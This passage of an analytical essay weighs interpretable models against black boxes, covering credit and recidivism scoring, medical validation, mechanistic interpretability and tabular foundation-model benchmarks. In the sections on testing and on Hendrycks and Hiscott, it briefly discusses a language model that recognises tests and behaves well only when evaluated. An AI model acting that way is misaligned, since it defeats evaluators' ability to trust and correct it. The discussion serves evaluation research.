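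A short list has other advantages in court. It requires less data entry, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Neither COMPAS nor the three rules consider how serious the current crime is, but anyone can see this from the rules, while judges may not know it about COMPAS. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. Better evidence comes from other studies of re-arrest that Rudin cites, in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones were about equally accurate under many definitions of the outcome.

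The credit data provide the most direct test. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, helped organise a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a FICO prize. The table shows results that Rudin and colleagues later published for the same data, which have 23 inputs.

| Model | Type | Correct predictions | AUC |
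|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | Black box | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Sparse GAM | Readable | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | Readable | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The two-layer model is the team's competition entry. It sorts the inputs into groups, such as those about late payments, computes a small score for each group and then combines the scores. A single decision tree with seven leaves was correct about 72% of the time. Most of these results have a margin of around two percentage points either way, so the table can't establish that the readable models are better, but it does make a large advantage for the black boxes on these data very unlikely.

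FICO, then called Fair, Isaac, had seen something similar decades earlier. In his comment on Breiman's paper, Hoadley reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is typical of noisy data. She thinks Breiman missed this because the readable models he considered were linear equations and trees built with CART, his own 1984 algorithm. CART picks one question at a time rather than searching for the best whole tree. The accuracy gap Breiman found between trees and forests therefore reflected CART's weakness as well as the accuracy lost by using a simpler model.

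Models with equal accuracy can still work very differently. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time in the credit data to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the two-layer model by 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit that borrowers had used raised the error measure of logistic regression by 23% and did not change that of the two-layer model. Replacing the black box with the readable model therefore changes how decisions are made, and some applicants may get a different answer even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

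### Where complex networks keep their lead

Rudin limits her claim to noisy outcomes. She accepts that neural networks dominate in computer vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy problems where a larger network can keep getting closer to perfect. She told AIhub that researchers currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. The systems that worry Amodei therefore have no interpretable alternative yet.

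Language doesn't fit the category well. Predicting the next word is noisy in Rudin's sense, because many different words can follow the same opening of a sentence, yet large networks do it far better than any readable model. The likely reason is the amount of text available for training. With enough examples, a complex model can learn fine patterns despite the noise, which is consistent with the formula for the gap between true and training error. Noise alone therefore doesn't rule out an accuracy gain.

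The boundary also doesn't fall neatly between images and tables. Pictures of handwritten digits contain little noise, but almost any method does well on them because the digits look so different from one another. Mammograms are images too, but using them to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer years later involves a noisy outcome. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk by Rudin, describes how her team studied a successful black box for this task and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. The team then built a much simpler model around those differences, which performed "nearly as well". The team accepted a small loss of accuracy, and it found the simpler model by first interpreting the black box. The case therefore supports research into explaining accurate models as well as replacing them.

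Rudin thinks a network can be partly interpretable even when it classifies ordinary photographs. Her colleagues added a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals but harder to train. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match contributed to the result, but the network still learns its own measure of similarity.

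Rudin also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can correct the output. For example, a doctor can check software's outline of an organ and correct it by hand. In the 2024 paper, she and her colleagues allow exceptions for perfectly accurate models and for tasks where nobody can find a practical way to build an interpretable one.

### What readable models cost

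The usual objection is that readable models take more work. To find a good rule list, for instance, CORELS looks for the model with the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible lists that, in the worst case, the search is too slow to finish. Black-box methods avoid this problem because they can improve a model through many small adjustments. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before turning to an algorithm.

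Better algorithms have since removed much of the computing time for problems of ordinary size. On the credit data, finding the seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds and finding a sparse GAM took 3.15 seconds. The labour is harder to eliminate, because someone has to decide which inputs are meaningful, what form of model the users can read and whether the result makes sense. Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody with this training, but she argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a bail system that a whole state will use, but less obvious for a small hospital that could buy a ready-made score.

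Users are also rarely satisfied with the first readable model, because they can see what is wrong with it. Rudin and colleagues therefore want software to return the whole Rashomon set instead of a single model. For the COMPAS data, their program listed the 1,365 best small trees, which users could browse for one that fitted their knowledge or treated groups more fairly. The team recommends fitting black boxes first, even if nobody will deploy them, to learn what accuracy is possible, and then trying to match that accuracy with a readable model.

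Commercial incentives are another obstacle to interpretable models. A company can charge for each use of a secret score, but would struggle to charge for three rules that fit on a card. Black boxes may therefore stay in use even where they are no more accurate, and the people they affect will still want explanations. Research into interpreting black boxes could be worth doing for those people, though for reasons other than accuracy. In 2018 Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The reporting rule would be more useful for settling this dispute, because it would produce the comparison missing from the Yale study of warning scores.

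### How a readable model can mislead

A person can read every curve in a GAM and still draw the wrong conclusion when inputs are correlated. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows this with artificial data generated from a known formula. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ was roughly the square of another input, x₃. A GAM with the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528, and a GAM that used x₃ in place of x₅ was hardly any worse, at 0.539. Someone who saw only the second model would find a clear curve for x₃ and might conclude that x₃ affects the outcome directly. But x₃ affects it only through other inputs, including x₅, which that model leaves out.

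Terms for pairs of inputs create another trap. One of the paper's examples is the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

Raising both inputs by one unit raises the result by 0.8, because the pair term outweighs the two single-input terms. A reader who looked only at the single-input terms would expect the result to fall, since each slopes downwards. If x₁ and x₂ usually rise together, as two measures of blood pressure would, the single-input curves are misleading for most patients.

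In both examples, the curves show exactly what the GAM computes, so a lender could use them to explain a refusal, and an engineer could use them to look for errors. They describe the world less reliably. A doctor who had only the second model would not learn that x₅ matters, and might overlook a treatment that acted on it directly. Black boxes have the same weakness, but people may trust a readable model more than they should because its curves look like findings.

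Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, so they can see which curves change from model to model. This is close to Rudin's proposal to use the Rashomon set. Showing several models also gives the experts more work, because they have to compare the models and decide which differences matter.

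## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

Some researchers think it is enough to know how well a black-box model works, while those who would explain or replace such models assume that someone needs to understand how they work. The first group often compares models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps.

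In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument comparing deep learning to medicine. As Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London thinks both produce powerful tools while knowledge of causes lags behind. On this view, a hospital should judge a model as it would judge a drug, by measuring what happens to patients, preferably in a randomised trial. If the model passes, its opacity is no reason to reject it.

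Theories about causes have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which were supposed to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A convincing explanation of a model could similarly harm patients if a hospital accepted it instead of testing the model.

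Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it can also do harm. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable models against the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice" because patients suffer when a less accurate model misses their illness. The charge applies only where the black-box model is actually more accurate.

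### What people want explanations for

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that it is unclear what people mean when they demand interpretability. Someone who asks for an understandable model might want to understand the prediction itself, how the model computed it, or what justifies it. Knowing how the model computed a prediction may not help justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, reports Krishnan's comparison to a person who is asked to justify an answer and describes which neurons fired.

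Krishnan also points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy, which they may be able to get in other ways. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare approval and default rates across groups without opening the model. This comparison works only if the lender knows which groups to compare, and it doesn't help where the law entitles someone to an explanation, as in the Austrian credit case. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

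In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warn against relying on explanations to justify a model's use in medicine. They want developers to validate systems on "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" and to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. Holm (2023) describes one reason for their doubts in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area mattered to the model, but not which feature of that area. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the map can reassure them even when the model relied on something else.

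This is an objection to explaining single predictions to doctors. It doesn't rule out developers using explanations while they build and check a model, and Holm says these critics accept that use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Some of these warnings require no access to the model's workings. For example, a developer can find out that the training data included few patients over 90 by counting the records.

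Holm thinks validation is not always enough, because patients are supposed to share in decisions about their treatment. He discusses an imagined case in which a black-box model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the others. Testing could supply some of the missing information, such as how often the cancer returns after each treatment in women like her. She would also want to know whether the model counted only survival or also quality of life, and its developers could tell her that without research into its internal computations. But to learn which facts about her case led the model to rank this treatment first, she would need an explanation of the model.

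### Trust based on behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes the most formal argument for testing. It describes a ladder of access to a model. At level 0, people don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at level 3, they can also see how it works.

Trusting a model, in Shen's account, means trusting it to meet a contract. The contract specifies the tasks T, the kind of data D that the model will encounter, and a rule S that equals 1 if the model f succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model's trustworthiness is the probability of success given the evidence B:

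P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Shen calls each piece of evidence a behaviour certificate. It pairs an observation with a conclusion that must not go further than the observation allows. For example, high accuracy on new patients at hospital A supports the conclusion that the model will do well there. Early developers of medical models often concluded that it would also do well at hospital B, which doesn't follow.

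The proof is that someone with level 2 access can run the model on any data and any task, and so can measure whatever the contract specifies. Level 2 is therefore enough for judging trust, and level 3 is unnecessary. Shen adds that level 3 is rarely enough without level 2. Programmers still test complex code that they can read, and some programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

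The weakness of this case is that analysts can run a model on any input but may not have suitable inputs or know the right answers. Testing for rare errors takes many such cases. If a model makes no dangerous error in n independent test cases, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error, and the result would hold only for cases from the same source.

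Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort and that interpretation sometimes needs much less data, particularly for showing that a model will fail. One network recognised photographs of chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in them. Anyone who knew this could predict, without collecting photographs of sauce without a spoon, that the network would do badly on them. Interpretation is less able to show that a model will do well, because a model that relies on sensible inputs may still combine them badly, so someone has to measure its accuracy anyway.

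### What the testing would involve

A hospital that wanted to rely on testing would start with external validation. It would run the model, unchanged, on records from places and years the developers had not used, and report results separately for different groups of patients. Many developers skip this step. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found that external validation was uncommon in that field.

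The hospital would then need a randomised trial, because a more accurate model may not improve patients' health. Nurses may ignore its alarms, or the alarms may come too late to act on. Turning the alarms on in randomly chosen wards would measure the combined effect of the model and the staff's response. Such trials have to be large. For an outcome as common as deterioration in the Yale data (4.6% of stays), a trial would need about 26,000 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4.1%. Randomising whole wards would require even more stays, since patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

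After the trial, the hospital would regularly compare the predicted risks with what happened, to check for drift, meaning changes in patients, equipment or medical practice that make the model less accurate. This comparison is harder to interpret when the warnings work. If nurses respond to an alarm and prevent a deterioration, the records show a false alarm, which can make the model look less accurate than it is.

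Developers can also stress-test a model by giving it blurred images, missing entries or unusual combinations of symptoms to see where it fails. Grote describes a team that trained a network to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, then set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. This resembles Breiman's shuffling test, which people usually count as a way of explaining a model. Many post-hoc explanations need only level 2 access, so research into them can also improve testing. The disagreement is sharper over mechanistic interpretability, which needs level 3 access.

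### Hendrycks and Hiscott on mechanistic interpretability

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that large networks are too complex to explain neuron by neuron, and that more than a decade of attempts has produced almost nothing. It makes sense to judge these two claims separately, because the first could be true even if the field had a few successes, and the poor record could have causes other than complexity.

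Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare the problem to weather forecasting, which meteorologists do without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

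This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against research on narrow questions. For example, there might be a short answer to whether a network processes a prompt differently when the prompt looks like a safety test, even if a full description of the network would be very long. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say it is only an assumption that a network reasons through processes people could grasp. That is fair, but the opposite is also an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

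The evidence on interpretability's record is more concrete. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished in a different data set. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified a group of components involved in one task. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations using a small number of active units, in the hope that each unit will match a recognisable concept. The autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind's researchers announced they were giving this work lower priority.

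These failures justify a lower estimate of q, the chance that research finds a fault in time. But Hendrycks and Hiscott chose the examples to support their case, and their list stops in May 2025. A few clear successes, for instance in audits where teams search a language model for a hidden fault, would weaken the claim about the record. But if the claim about complexity is right, such successes will remain isolated however much funders spend.

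Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons, and say they have used it to make models more honest. They don't propose to rely on testing alone, so their essay supports moving money from mechanistic interpretability to representation engineering.

### Whether test results carry over

Grote's main reply to London is that results from drug trials carry over to new patients better than results from trials of models. A drug that works in one city usually works in the next, partly because human bodies are alike. A model's accuracy also depends on cameras, record-keeping and local habits, which can differ between two hospitals in the same city. Drug trials still must include the relevant groups of patients, and philosophers dispute how far even their results carry over.

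Grote gives the example of a model that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs. It outperformed eye specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that it could not grade. This shows that models need to be tested where they will be used, even if they did well in development. It is weaker evidence for explaining models, because people discovered the problem by trying the model at the hospital, and even a perfect explanation of the network would not have included the hospital's lighting.

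His other example supports explanation more strongly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, and found that many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing at a second hospital would reveal the problem only if these clues differed there. If both hospitals marked their images the same way, the networks would pass, and might fail years later when one hospital bought a new scanner. Grote thinks heat maps can reveal glaring shortcuts like these but can't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. He also accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to do so.

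Models are easier to test locally than drugs, which makes the reply less damaging. A hospital can run a new model on past patients' records, then on current patients without staff acting on its output. This costs far less than a new drug trial and deals with many differences between hospitals, but it can't cover conditions that have not yet occurred anywhere, such as a new disease.

Testing also requires an independent way of knowing the right answer. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can trust opaque methods for turning telescope data into pictures when other methods provide independent checks, and that they then have little need to make the opaque methods explainable. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that scientists often have no such check. Her main example is the Large Hadron Collider, where algorithms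 keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discard the rest. Physicists could save a random sample of the discarded collisions, but if the algorithms were discarding an extremely rare kind of event, the sample would probably not contain one.

Language models are harder to test, because a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test. Shen assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is true if its random settings are fixed. But this doesn't help when the test inputs differ recognisably from real ones, and more tests of the same kind would then give more false reassurance. Developers can make tests more realistic and monitor models in use, but testers have most reason to want evidence from inside the network when a model might recognise a test.

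Supporters of testing should change their minds if researchers who interpret models repeatedly find serious faults in ones that have already passed external validation and stress tests, with less time and money than further testing would take. Faults in poorly tested models would be weaker evidence, since ordinary testing might have caught them. Supporters of explanation should change their minds if teams who can only run a model find as many hidden faults as teams who can also look inside it, given the same time and money. They should also become less confident if locally tested models stay accurate for years despite changes in equipment and patients.

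## How large the accuracy gain is, and on which data

The case for explaining a black-box model is strongest where it is clearly more accurate than every readable model, and how often that happens depends on the data. On many credit datasets, the two kinds of model are almost equally accurate. On one set of wind-tunnel measurements, the best black box has little more than half the error of the best readable model in the same comparison.

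### Why more data can favour complex models

A model's error on new cases is the sum of three parts:

error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

Noise is the error that even a perfect rule would make. Approximation error comes from choosing a class of models too simple for the true pattern, such as straight lines for a curve. Estimation error comes from having limited data, so that the analyst ends up with a model somewhat worse than the best one in the class. Statisticians call the last two parts together the excess error:

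L(f̂) − L₀ = [L(f*) − L₀] + [L(f̂) − L(f*)]

Here f̂ is the fitted model, f* is the best model in the class, and L₀ is the noise. The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error.

When a model with p parameters is fitted to n cases by least squares, the estimation error is roughly σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose σ² is 1, and a simple model with 20 parameters has an approximation error of 0.04 because it misses a bend in the data. A complex model with 1,000 parameters has no approximation error.

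| Training cases | Error of the simple model | Error of the complex model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.042 | 1.100 |
| 100,000 | 1.040 | 1.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.040 | 1.001 |

The simple model is more accurate with 10,000 cases and less accurate with 100,000, and the two models are equally accurate at about 24,500. Beyond that point, more data hardly reduces the simple model's error, because nearly all of its excess error comes from its form. Neither model's error can fall below 1.

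Raising the noise to 4 moves the crossing point to about 98,000 cases, and even with unlimited data the complex model's error is only 1% lower than the simple model's. With noise of 0.25, the models are equally accurate at about 6,000 cases, and with unlimited data the complex model's error is 14% lower. So with more noise, the complex model needs more data to overtake the simple one and reduces error by a smaller percentage, as Rudin's argument implies.

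A GAM has a lower approximation error than a linear model because it can fit curves. A complex model can reduce its estimation error by using what it has learned from other data sets. Both interpretable and complex models have improved in these ways, so a comparison from a few years ago may no longer hold.

### Comparisons that found little or no gain

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, on ten yes-or-no tasks and ten in which the model predicts a number. The GAMs were about as accurate as the black boxes. Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp ran a larger comparison on nearly 100 data sets. Readable models lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them but lost some on the rest, so an organisation with one prediction problem needs to know which group its own data belong to.

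*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a single readable model. A GA2M is a GAM with added terms for pairs of inputs. This one fits each input with curves at three levels of detail and combines them. It was run on the 300 data sets of the public benchmark TALENT, without adjusting its settings for individual data sets, and came 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. On average, both it and the benchmark's leading models did only slightly better than a standard neural network, so the differences near the top were small.

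This model may be hard to read because it includes a term for every pair of inputs. On loan data with 23 inputs, a person would have to study 253 surfaces as well as 23 curves. Each surface can be drawn, but few loan officers would look at them all. A version with only a few pairs would be a fairer example of a readable model, but it might be less accurate.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets but included no black boxes, so its results don't measure the accuracy gain. They are useful for choosing which interpretable models to compare with a black box. In regression, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, usually performed best. In classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set did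 little to predict which would be. A hospital that tried a single interpretable method on a yes-or-no outcome could therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by giving up the black box.

### Foundation models for tables

A random forest or boosted model is trained from scratch on each new data set. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on millions of other tables before it is applied to the user's data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one was trained at the Chinese company Bairong.

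The network was trained only on synthetic data. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, gives each variable a random function of its causes, and generates rows of values. It then hides some of the variables and picks one of the rest as the outcome to predict. If the other columns contain no usable information about the outcome, the program discards the table. The network receives some rows with their outcomes and others without, and training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the missing outcomes. The first stage of training alone ran for 500,000 steps with 64 tables in each, or 32 million tables.

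Once the network is trained, a hospital could give it a table of past patients along with the new ones. The network would then predict the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without changing any of its roughly 29 million weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Fitting 29 million weights from scratch to data on a thousand patients would normally produce an enormous estimation error. The earlier training avoids most of this error because it has taught the network what relationships in tables tend to look like. This probably explains why foundation models first became the most accurate on small data sets, where simple models would seem safest. Accuracy also depends heavily on the invented tables. When Cheng and colleagues improved them without changing an existing network's design, its rating on regression tasks rose by 228 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten wins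 for every loss.

These models are even harder to interpret than a random forest, which is a fixed set of trees that someone could print. A foundation model's prediction depends on its weights and on every row of the table the user supplies, so there is no separate model of the hospital's patients to inspect. Research into how these models work has begun. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of the computations inside several of them, which found that they predict largely by comparing a new row with similar known ones and that many of their later layers do little. Cheng's team used this finding to decide which part of their own model to improve.

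### The TabArena ranking

To build TabArena, a public benchmark that keeps adding new models, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, artificial data, data with errors they couldn't repair and tasks that nobody would face in practice. They treated each data set as a round of matches between models and rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times in eleven.

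The table shows selected results from October 2026, when the ranking had 99 entries, many of them versions of the same model. "Tuned" means the testers tried up to 200 settings, and "combined" means they averaged several of the resulting models. The third column, which Erickson and colleagues call improvability, shows how much lower the best entry's error on each data set was than the listed entry's, averaged over the 51 data sets.

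| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (readable, tuned and combined) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest (standard settings) | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model (readable, tuned and combined) | 988 | 33.8% |

The top foundation model is 703 points above the EBM, which gives it an expected win rate of about 98%. LightGBM should beat the EBM about 71% of the time. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction in 2001, but the EBM, a readable model, should now beat a random forest with default settings on about four data sets in five.

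The EBM seems to have had a fair chance. Its developers chose the range of settings to try, and some of its training runs went past the one-hour limit that applied to other models. The organisers have an interest in the outcome, since several of them built competing models, and Cheng and colleagues entered one of their own. Erickson and colleagues also used each data set as they found it. They didn't let anyone correct records or construct better inputs, and Rudin thinks readable models help most at that stage. The ranking therefore compares only algorithms, and a team that spent a month working on the data with hospital staff might see a different accuracy gap.

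### From ranks to sizes

Elo counts wins and ignores their margins. A model that beat another by 0.001 on every data set would get the same rating as one that beat it by 0.1. Improvability is better for judging whether a gain matters. Its formula for one data set is

(error of this model − error of the best model) / error of this model

For a yes-or-no task, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the best model on some task has an AUC of 0.900, its error is 0.100. An improvability of 20.6% would then give the EBM an error of 0.126 and an AUC of 0.874. LightGBM's improvability of 17.1% would give it an AUC of 0.879. In this example, the EBM's AUC is 0.026 below the best model's and 0.005 below LightGBM's.

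The comparison is slightly unfair to every individual model, because the best entry can differ between data sets and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Even the top-rated foundation model has an improvability of 4.4%. The EBM's improvability has risen from 14.4% in the 2025 results, and most of the increase must come from better black boxes, since the data sets are the same.

An average can hide large differences between tasks, but Erickson and colleagues give the 2025 scores for each data set, including 30 yes-or-no tasks. Across these 30, the median advantage of the best single black box over the best EBM or linear model is 0.006 in AUC, so the black box ranks six more pairs of cases correctly in every thousand. The difference is 0.010 or less on 21 of the tasks and above 0.020 on only three. These figures probably overstate the gain a little, because there were many more black boxes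 than readable models, and picking the best model in each group after seeing the results favours the larger group.

By comparison, eCART's AUC in the Yale hospitals was 0.066 higher than that of the pencil-and-paper NEWS score. That is eleven times the median difference here, where both kinds of model had the same inputs. NEWS is a much cruder model than an EBM, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, they suggest that a readable model with eCART's inputs could have achieved much of its gain over NEWS.

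### Whether the gain survives noise

Testing Rudin's claim about noisy problems requires a measure of noise, which can't be observed directly in real data. The best AUC that any model reaches is a rough substitute. A low AUC suggests that the outcome is hard to predict from the available inputs, although it could also mean that every model has missed a pattern. Dividing the 30 tasks by their best AUC gives three groups of ten.

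| Best AUC any model reached | Tasks | Median AUC gain | Median cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 (most noise) | 10 | 0.005 | 2% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 10 | 0.007 | 5% |
| Above 0.90 (least noise) | 10 | 0.007 | 14% |

As a share of the remaining error, the gain is much smaller on noisier tasks, as Rudin would expect. In absolute terms, it is about the same on noisy and less noisy tasks, because the least noisy tasks have so little error left to remove. On a data set about airline passengers' satisfaction, the AUC rises only from 0.986 to 0.995, but this removes almost two thirds of the error. A few tasks like that greatly raise the average improvability, so the 20.6% figure is a poor guide to what a lender or hospital would gain.

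The next table lists some of the tasks closest to the decisions in this dispute, followed by two exceptions.

| Task | Best readable AUC | Best black-box AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Serious trouble repaying debts | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Diabetic patients' return to hospital | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Onset of diabetes | 0.840 | 0.844 |
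| Drivers' acceptance of a coupon | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Faults in software modules | 0.736 | 0.776 |

The home-equity task uses the same kind of credit data as FICO's competition, where Rudin's team entered a readable model. The black boxes of 2025 still had almost no advantage on this task. The debt and hospital results are similar. A gain of 0.002 would be hard to notice without a very large number of decisions, but it might still be worth having for a bank with millions of customers, provided that it persisted when the economy changed.

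The coupon data, which Rudin helped introduce, fit her position poorly. A driver's decision to accept a coupon must depend on many things the data leave out, yet the best black box beat the EBM by 0.045, the largest difference among the 30 tasks. This is plausibly because the offer's appeal depends on several circumstances at once, such as the time of day, the type of shop and who else is in the car. An EBM has terms for only some pairs of inputs, so it would miss such combinations. Noise shrinks a complex model's advantage, but some of it can remain if the data contain a strong pattern that the readable model can't represent.

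Readable models don't always do best on medical data either. On a data set about health risks in pregnancy, the EBM had a log loss, an error measure that penalises a model for being confident and wrong, of 0.557. The best foundation model's was 0.405, or 27% lower. That difference is too large to ignore, but a clinic would need to check how much of it would remain with its own patients.

The accuracy gain varies more on regression tasks. The EBM had the lowest error of any single model in predicting people's medical expenses, and it came within 1% of the best in predicting food delivery times. Both outcomes depend heavily on events that don't appear in the data. Another task is to predict the noise an aircraft wing section makes in a wind tunnel from the air speed, the angle of the wing and a few other measurements. Physics largely determines the noise, and the inputs interact strongly. The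 EBM's typical error was 1.935 decibels, compared with 1.074 for the best foundation model. On a task about the structure of proteins, the best model's error was 31% lower than the EBM's.

The pattern does not always hold, even here. Wine tasters' grades are surely noisy, but the best model's error in predicting them was 13% lower than the EBM's.

These figures come from 2025. The foundation models of late 2026 are more accurate, but it is less clear whether they have improved much on noisy tasks. Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may do less well on noisy real data with weak patterns, because their program discarded synthetic training tables of that kind. If other developers filter their training tables in the same way, the recent progress may be concentrated on tasks where black boxes already had the larger advantage. Published averages can't confirm this. In the October 2026 ranking,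 the EBM's improvability was 22% in classification and 16% in regression, but an average over 38 data sets is weak evidence about credit scoring.

### Accuracy when the data change

All of these scores come from test cases that resemble the training cases. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out data sets in which later cases differ from earlier ones, although such data sets are common in hospitals and banks. A model with a small advantage on familiar cases could lose it when conditions change.

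Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by using a search program to look for a region of each data set that would be hard to predict from the rest of the data. The cases inside the region became the test set, and the others became the training set. With house prices, for example, this could mean training a model on small and large houses and testing it on those in between. The relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, but the training set has no examples from the test region.

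They then compared the accuracy of their GA2M with LightGBM's, using R². R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The GA2M's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 data sets. On data about the strength of concrete, the GA2M's fell by 0.19 and LightGBM's by 0.46. The average difference between the two falls was 0.25, but two extreme results account for much of that, and the median was 0.12.

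A likely reason is that smooth curves continue across a gap, while boosted trees predict in flat steps based on the nearest training cases. If so, the advantage comes from smoothness and has little to do with readability. A neural network might share this advantage, but the study didn't include one in this test.

There are other reasons for caution. The 22 data sets are all regression tasks with numerical inputs, and the researchers dropped 18 others, mostly because both models failed on the shifted cases or because neither had predicted the ordinary ones well. A model that starts with a lower score also has less room to fall, so a smaller fall doesn't guarantee a better final score. Most importantly, the study tested only one kind of change, a hole in the data. It didn't test cases like the lactate test, where a hospital's new policy changes what an input means. A readable model that relied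 on the test order would also go wrong, but its users would have a better chance of seeing why.

There is less evidence from natural changes in data. BeyondArena, a second benchmark in the report by Cheng and colleagues, has 142 data sets. Some of them test a model on later records or on groups, such as patients or companies, that were absent from the training data. Foundation models also lead on BeyondArena, but the best one is 279 Elo points above LightGBM, compared with 547 on TabArena. The lead might be smaller because the data changed, but BeyondArena also has many more very large data sets, so the cause is uncertain.

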